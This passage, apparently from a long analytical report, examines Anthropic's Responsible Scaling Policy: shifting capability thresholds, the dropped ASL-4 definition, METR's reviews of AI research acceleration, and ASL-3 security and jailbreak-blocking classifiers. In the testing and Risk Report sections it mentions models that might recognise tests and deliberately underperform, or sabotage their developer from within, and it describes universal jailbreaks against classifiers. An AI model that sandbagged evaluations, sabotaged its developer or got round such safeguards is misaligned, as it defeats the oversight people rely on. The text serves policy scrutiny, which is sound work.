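| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals |
| AI R&D-5 | Cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, and probably another written case |

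"Effective scaling" combines growth in computing power with growth in how efficiently a developer uses it. The numbers in the threshold names are confusing because they don't always match the numbers of the safeguards. For example, a model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security.

Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and instead put them on a separate list of abilities to investigate. It left out persuasion because it didn't think anyone understood that ability well enough. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 still has no row for cyberattacks.

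### How precise could a threshold be?

None of the four definitions came with a named test and a pass mark. If a model had raised a novice's chance of building a biological weapon from 1% to 3%, testers applying CBRN-3 would have had to decide for themselves whether that was "significant" help.

Forum users such as Campos had complained about this kind of vagueness since 2023. The usual reply was that measuring dangerous abilities was an unsolved research problem, so nobody could yet write anything more precise.

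Anthropic took a similar view in October 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be triggered well before a model was dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it could not "presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called flexibility the "fundamental design principle" of version 3.0.

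Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so they no longer registered improvements in the models. Models would probably have passed any threshold score set in 2023 long before then, and the company would still have had to work out whether that meant they were dangerous.

But without a fixed test, more depended on the company's judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had to judge whether a model that could do much of the job of an "entry-level researcher" could do all of it, even though that standard had sounded fairly concrete.

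The autonomy checkpoint was more precise. By 2025 it was the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help. Anthropic set it below both AI research thresholds, so if a model couldn't do those tasks, testers could rule out the more serious abilities. The company also aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

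This undercuts the claim that precision had to wait for better science, because Anthropic could write a rough, early trigger and attach some preparation to it without being able to say exactly where the danger began. In 2026 it acknowledged that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds for AI research might be sensible, but version 3.4 doesn't include any.

### The missing definition of ASL-4

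The 2023 policy did set one firm deadline. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to define which abilities counted as ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was getting close to them.

Anthropic withdrew that promise in version 2.1. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

The withdrawal was easy to miss. Anthropic recorded it in the policy document's changelog. On its website, however, the company described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider the list but not the promise it replaced.

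Less than two months later, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3 protections. That day the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published an article, later copied to the EA Forum, arguing that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because it was treating a model as ASL-3 while its policy still didn't publicly define ASL-4. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Lovely disclosed having received funding from the Omidyar Network, which has also invested in Anthropic.

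An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite, which had changed how ASLs worked. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, saying changes had to go through a set process that ended with the board. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this response to the article, along with a correction that the main version history didn't explicitly flag the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did discuss it.

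Anthropic's later response was partly accurate. The policy did contain CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, and it tied both to ASL-4 standards. But since October 2024 "ASL-4" had meant a set of safeguards, which the policy barely described. Anthropic indicated that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states, and it promised more detail on the weapons safeguards in "a future update". As Lovely pointed out, the policy also lacked the warning-sign tests that Anthropic had promised in 2023. The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 doesn't match the company's changelog, which dates the decision to drop that promise to March 2025.

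Whether Anthropic broke its promise is harder to settle. It had withdrawn the promise before it released Opus 4, and it applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had crossed the threshold. A commenter under the article was confused by that distinction and asked whether it meant Anthropic hadn't technically broken the promise. But the promise also covered developing such models, and Anthropic had very probably started work on Opus 4 by the end of March.

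The timing and disclosure are easier to criticise, because Anthropic dropped the promise just before it was due and left the change out of the summary that most readers would see.

One commenter in the thread agreed that this was bad but thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted the risks nor took reasonable precautions. Another pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week earlier, and Lovely agreed that that change was the more significant retreat.

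### New thresholds in 2026

Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold from the policy within two months of the admission about Opus 4.6. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the comparable threshold was a model that could replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which the company took to mean within a factor of five. A model could automate the work of a junior employee, and of many senior ones, without reaching that threshold.

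Version 3.1 covers some of the same risk with a different threshold. It applies to AI systems that a company relies on so heavily, and gives so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such systems make a strong argument that the systems won't do this. AI R&D-4 had required a comparable argument, but Anthropic now expects to meet the standard and doesn't guarantee it.

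The weapons thresholds also changed, and by April they covered chemical and biological weapons but no longer radiological or nuclear ones. The more serious of the two thresholds applied to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors (such as moderately resourced teams with expert support) make weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

In May, version 3.3 replaced this with AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, trying to do without a type of specialist that may number only in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Testers judge what the model adds by comparison with a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. These details partly answer the old complaint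 about vagueness.

The revision lowered the amount of damage needed to meet the threshold but required more of the model. This affected the result in August, when, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but didn't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, although it required uplift towards weapons far worse than COVID-19, which is stricter than requiring uplift in general.

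A model that crosses this threshold creates few new obligations for Anthropic. The company must extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

### Doubling progress or doubling productivity

Version 3.0 described the AI research threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out to Anthropic that this could mean either doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder.

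In a footnote to version 3.1, Anthropic gives an example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective scale-up. Fitting two such years into one would mean an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9).

The effect of doubling researchers' productivity depends on how much progress relies on researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power triples every year regardless, and that the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' productivity. We use the square root because researchers also need computing power for experiments, so doubling their productivity would less than double the speed of algorithmic progress.

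Under this assumption, doubling productivity makes algorithmic progress about 1.41 times as fast, so algorithms become about 4.7 (3^1.41) times as efficient over the year instead of three times. To get the full 81-fold scale-up with the same growth in computing power, they would have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, which would take nine times the productivity.

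| Illustrative year | Computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× |
| Researchers twice as productive | 3× | 4.7× | 14× |
| Researchers nine times as productive | 3× | 27× | 81× |

Other assumptions would change the figures, but doubling productivity would still fall short. Even if algorithmic progress depended only on researchers, doubling productivity would produce only a 27-fold scale-up.

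Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a similar calculation in a post on a personal blog, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra also assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, and estimated that doubling overall progress initially takes about four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra put the current requirement at perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

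In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the more demanding reading, which requires AI to double the rate of progress in overall capabilities. It also stopped using 2018–2024 as the baseline and instead required progress to be twice as fast as it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to its research. Outsiders can at least study what happened between 2018 and 2024, but Anthropic has to estimate the new baseline because nobody can observe how fast it would now be progressing without AI.

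That comparison led to another problem. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. In July, Anthropic decided such a case shouldn't count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

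Since version 3.4, therefore, the threshold has also required progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. A continuation of the trend must now seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas in April the threshold required only that it "could". Both changes made the threshold harder to meet.

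### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In a 10 November 2026 amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on expected progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph, which Anthropic had changed over 15 days. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The 10 November version, which contained the decision, no longer included the statement that Anthropic hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

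A day before the decision, Anthropic had written in the system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner thought both statements could be true, since one was about a single model and the other was about the direction of the company's research.

The text allowed this. Anthropic could meet the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers, which it didn't think Mythos 5.2 was close to doing. It could also meet the threshold if it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that was plausibly due in substantial part to automated research. Zinner argued that expectations matter because benchmarks only show faster progress after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would make its safety decisions too late.

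But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because the filing didn't specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. According to Zinner, the material Anthropic redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included forecasts for future models.

Meeting the threshold didn't in itself require Anthropic to pause. Under Anthropic's plan, the company has to:

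- pursue ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than the participants in its bug bounty programmes
- report publicly on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party

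Anthropic has to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. One is when it has clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model and it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The earlier policy, version 2.2, was stricter. It required at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop state-level thieves, for a model that caused "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" (the AI R&D-5 threshold). Version 3.4 lists comparable security among its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these unilaterally. The company therefore reached a threshold much like AI R&D-5 without incurring the obligation that used to come with it.

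Forum writers began reacting before the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, called the warning that Anthropic might imminently meet the threshold "a highly scary sentence" for a company to put in its S-1. The next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because METR had found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before and thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra hadn't worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version.

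In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relayed Cotra's reading and found METR's results less surprising than the fact that others, including Greenblatt, hadn't expected them. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate ranged widely, from about 1.3 to 3 times, so it doesn't establish that progress had doubled.

Cotra and Anthropic concluded within days of each other that the company had met the threshold, but Cotra relied on progress that had already happened, while Anthropic relied on progress it expected. If Cotra was right, the company recognised the threshold late, possibly by several months, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by mid-July.

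## Testing: the company as judge of its own models

Under every version of the RSP, a threshold takes effect only when Anthropic decides that a model has reached it. The company's own staff run the tests, write up the results and judge what they mean. Since late 2025, outsiders have been able to see much more of this process.

### From a test to a decision

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to test a model each time its effective computing power (raw computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the company used it) grew fourfold. It also required tests every three months, because better fine-tuning or tools can make an existing model more dangerous. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning when a model had only a sixth of the effective computing power at which it would become dangerous.

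The fourfold interval depended on that sixfold margin. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective computing power, so the tests should raise an alarm at 100. A model that narrowly passes at 99 units is tested again at 396, still well below 600. Without the margin, a model could pass at 590 units and reach 2,360 before the computing rule required another test.

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, so they have to put effort into elicitation. They can use techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, in which the model attempts a task several times and they keep the best attempt. Someone misusing the model could use the same techniques, so a test that leaves them out can make the model look safer than it is.

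Under the October 2024 policy, the testers' findings went into an internal Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether Anthropic had ruled out the dangerous ability. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the current officer is Sam McCandlish, a company co-founder. Karnofsky, who has advised the officer, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the officer also meets regularly with people in many departments to coordinate the safeguards. The officer therefore helps decide whether a model needs stronger protections and helps get them built.

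Several groups can object. The board and the LTBT oversee the policy, and since version 3.2 Anthropic has had to brief the trust regularly. Employees can report suspected violations under a separate policy, which Anthropic expanded in February 2026 to allow informal inquiries. An internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for safety mistakes. When Anthropic wrote a trial risk report in 2025, it gave that team the full text and asked whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). But neither the team nor the trust has the final say on a test result.

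### Four shortfalls in the first year

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. Anthropic listed four places where it had fallen short of the letter of its requirements:

1. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation.
2. It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with different ones without amending the policy, which on one reading of an ambiguous text it should have done.
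3. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N.
4. In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It relied on observation and rough predictions because it had no method that could predict the margin with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the first two, since three days hardly matter and the company thought its replacement tasks measured the same ability better. The other two raise doubts about whether passing a test meant anything. Hubinger's critic had worried in 2023 about techniques that testers hadn't thought of, but Anthropic's testers knew about chain-of-thought prompting and still left it out of some tests. The missing margin also weakens Hubinger's answer, which was to limit scaling between tests, because that limit only helps if the tests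 detect dangerous capabilities early enough.

Anthropic defended the missing margin by saying that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, so rough predictions were good enough for the time being. It acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Readers could take this review as a sign of candour or of a policy that nobody enforces. Forum regulars have made both arguments about Anthropic's testing, though not always about these four lapses. The argument for candour is that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the missing techniques or the missing margin if Anthropic hadn't disclosed them. Mowshowitz took this view of the company's disclosures in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August 2026, having expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic reported, but not that it would report them all.

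The second reading goes back to 2023, when a LessWrong commenter argued that the commitment to test wasn't concrete, because Anthropic could always say it felt its tests were good enough. The 2024 review came fairly close to what the commenter described. Anthropic identified the lapses, decided they were harmless, and in three of the four cases changed the policy's text, including by doubling the three-month interval. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its own compliance.

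These readings are compatible, because a company can report honestly on rules that only it enforces. The review is decent evidence that Anthropic will admit mistakes when doing so has small consequences, but weaker evidence of what it would do if admitting a breach meant delaying a model.

### Results that settle nothing

Even a test that is run on time and draws out a model's abilities well may not show whether the model has reached a capability threshold. The policy in force in May 2025 required Anthropic to assume a model had reached a threshold unless the company could rule that out, so Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

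This was a sensible response to an inconclusive result. Anthropic had the protections ready, so if the model turned out to be harmless, the company would only have wasted some effort and annoyed some customers with false alarms. The question was still open nine months later, as Karnofsky admitted.

Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the period when a company can no longer make a good case that the risks are low but can't yet convince a broad audience that they are high. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it. During that time, its test results can justify precautions inside the company, but they won't persuade competitors or governments to act.

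Precaution is also much more disruptive at the next level. Under the old policy, a model that reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 would have needed protection against state-backed theft. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. If Anthropic had treated a model as having reached one of these thresholds because it couldn't rule that out, as it had with ASL-3, it would have had to pause or restrict development in this way.

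Karnofsky said this affected the people assessing the risk. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

Karnofsky, who led the policy's redesign, describes pressure on how staff interpreted test results. Because of his role, his account is probably the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic shouldn't judge its own models. Some critics predicted worse in 2023. They expected companies to suppress dangerous abilities or find ways around the tests.

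Karnofsky's solution was to reduce the consequences of a bad result. Under version 3.0, Anthropic describes the level of risk, and a high level no longer automatically triggers a pause. Karnofsky argues that this makes it easier to be honest. That is plausible, but the company's assessments become more trustworthy by losing much of their purpose, which was to make Anthropic pause when the risk was too high.

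Anthropic had trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but it had already found a way to postpone answering the question. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report examines whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic would have had to write a similar argument for a model that crossed AI R&D-4, so it did much of the work that a positive result would have required while maintaining that the result was negative.

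### Asking the staff

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability were becoming less able to measure improvement, so it also asked employees how much the models helped them. A LessWrong post highlighted the figures in the Opus 4.5 system card. The median heavy user reported being twice as productive, and the mean response was more than three times. The poster thought Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration in the near future, but also suspected the employees' figures were inflated.

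Another reader didn't believe them, citing a 2025 trial in which METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. The models in that trial were much weaker than Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 may not slow programmers down, but people's estimates of their own speed-up are still unreliable.

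METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR found that the report's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from Opus 4.6. The respondents' estimates may have been wrong, and the respondents also worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer.

Measures of output can't simply replace opinions either. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's published figures on how much code it was producing to argue that its researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive, though he added that others at METR disagreed. One commenter said their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Another considered a case where coding had taken up half of a researcher's time and every result still required the same amount of other work.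 Even infinitely fast coding could then only double the researcher's output.

By October 2026 the staff estimates had become hard to relate to the threshold. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa, and put the company's overall progress at about twice its earlier rate.

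### What the Risk Reports added

Version 3.0 replaced much of the old pass-or-fail testing with Risk Reports, which also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. The second report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. The models it covers include one that Anthropic calls Model 2 and, according to The Next Web, has no plans to release.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) noted that two of Anthropic's four risk ratings had worsened since February, though none was higher than "low". Anthropic raised the risk that models pursue the wrong goals in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its safeguards. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had stopped registering improvement.

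In the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, in which case better prompting wouldn't necessarily elicit its full abilities. The report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment, which is an interesting experiment but isn't an independent check.

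Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but decided he had been wrong, because Anthropic was volunteering a lot of new information, some of it alarming. The LTBT, however, had not used its new power to request an external review of the August report. Anthropic had arranged the outside reviews that did take place.

### METR's reviews

METR first reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report, which argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the assessment. A METR employee told LessWrong readers that METR had never had so much access in an evaluation, and that Anthropic's report was the most rigorous document of its kind.

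The next reviews led to revisions. METR reviewed the February 2026 sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and then a new version that Anthropic sent in March, and METR (2026) expected the public text to change accordingly. METR also wrote two versions of its critical review of the February Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, for this review, METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Outside review could therefore get Anthropic to improve its argument, but neither case shows that it changed a decision about a model.

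The terms of outside reviews have varied a lot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

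METR's investigation of automated research was much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

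This access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) relayed this to investors. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

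METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the acceleration threshold.

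METR's own number is far from exact. It measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

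METR also had evidence beyond the benchmarks, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds as Anthropic.

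Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the investigation at all. He also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full assessment. A subpoena would address a limit on METR, which sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the team at six people. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

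Anthropic gave up its veto over what this team publishes. It can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted contents. These terms are better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

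SE Gyges had rejected the whole idea a month earlier, after Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" on three grounds:

- METR isn't independent enough.
- It has too few staff.
- It has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

On METR's independence, Gyges quoted its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

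METR's conduct since then counts against the strongest version of the first objection. It publicly contradicted Anthropic about automated research, one of the most commercially sensitive subjects, and had already called the company's February argument inadequate. Social ties might still have softened its judgments in ways that outsiders can't see, and the redactions make this harder to check. The concern about staffing also remains. Even the eleven-week investigation relied on records and interviews, and METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

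Gyges's third objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency with legal powers over those banks. METR can't order another test, declare that a model has crossed a threshold, or stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The charge that Anthropic judges its own models is weaker than it was in 2023, when outsiders had little evidence beyond what Anthropic chose to publish. People who have seen much of the private evidence can now say publicly that the company got something wrong. They can't make the company act, though, and their criticism may come too late to affect its decision. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its correction on 5 November, almost four months later.

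## Safeguards: protecting model weights and resisting misuse

When Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, its policy called for both the ASL-3 security and deployment standards. Filters and monitoring on Anthropic's own products wouldn't be enough, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

### What Anthropic had to build

Under the security standard in version 2.2, Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights. The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected the work to take roughly 5–10% of its staff.

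Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. One requires any employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires.

The most experimental control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. Copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second, for example, would take more than 11 days, which might give security staff time to notice. In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to tighten them.

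Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees working on security and related areas, just inside the expected range. A year earlier, it had put the share at around 8% and expected it to grow. The company was hiring quickly, so the number of security staff may still have risen.

The deployment standard required protections that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic had to show that testers acting as realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy set no pass mark for these tests, partly because the right mark would depend on how quickly the company could detect and fix a failure.

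Anthropic's main defence was Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and blocked dangerous exchanges as they happened. To train them, the company described prohibited uses, weapons-related uses that were potentially acceptable, and clearly harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. Slower systems checked conversations afterwards, and a bug bounty paid outsiders who reported jailbreaks. Anthropic aimed to strengthen the classifiers against each new jailbreak within days or weeks. It exempted some vetted organisations whose legitimate research would trigger the classifiers.

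At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They targeted in particular "universal" jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that reliably get past the protections. Biosecurity experts had told Anthropic that AI would mostly help with weapons through repeated exchanges over a long period, so someone who got one forbidden answer would still need many more.

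### A footnote changed eight days before release

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its security had to stop. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so sophisticated insiders with no connection to a state now fell outside the standard too.

The footnote also defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covered any insider who had standing access to "systems that process model weights" or could ask for temporary access. An insider with no such access was a "basic" risk, which Anthropic still had to guard against.

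Suppose an engineer who maintains the servers that run Claude decides to sell the weights to a criminal gang. Before 14 May, the standard covered theft by that engineer because no state was involved. After that date it didn't, even if the attempt was clumsy. The standard covered theft by an accountant with no access to those servers both before and after the change.

On 22 May, the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not defined ASL-4. The next day Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so that it could meet its own requirements. Unlike the missing definition, the footnote affected protections that Anthropic needed immediately.

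Greenblatt's first concern was that nobody outside the company knew how many people the exclusion covered. It could cover a large share of the technical staff if it included everyone who could work with the weights other than through a locked-down interface. Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could exclude these employees and still stop organised criminals, who often break in by hacking an employee to use their access. The requirement for a second person's approval partly addresses this, since one stolen account shouldn't be enough to reach the weights.

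In the policy's changelog, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It said the few employees who could steal the weights didn't change the risk much. At AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, Anthropic was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

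Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons, but pointed out that people might steal a valuable model for other reasons and it could then spread widely. Greenblatt found the argument about AI research much weaker, because a stolen model that could do a junior researcher's job might speed up a less careful developer. ASL-3 security also had to be sufficient until a model reached the next threshold, and Greenblatt thought Anthropic might not require anything stronger until AI was making research something like five times as fast.

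Anthropic's reasoning was fairly good for Opus 4 itself, since an amateur terrorist is unlikely to get the weights from a corrupt Anthropic engineer. Greenblatt also thought that somewhat weaker security for that model was not very dangerous. But the company also applied the exclusion to the AI research threshold, where the case for it was poor.

### Had Anthropic already broken the policy?

Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic had been out of compliance. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company couldn't rule out that a model had reached the threshold. If Anthropic's security met only the new wording at that point, the company would have been in breach until 14 May.

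Greenblatt offered some innocent explanations. The policy allowed temporary measures, so Anthropic might have used some that met the old wording. It might also have made its decision about Opus 4 after changing the footnote, but then it would have decided at most eight days before release, and Greenblatt hoped that wasn't true.

Anthropic had at least prepared in advance by deciding, after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to build ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model whether or not that model needed them. Anthropic didn't state in its report on those protections when it concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so outsiders can't check the dates.

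Karnofsky's account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* makes the suspicion more plausible. He wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with permission to access the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard that didn't require stopping sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met it even without its limits on outgoing data.

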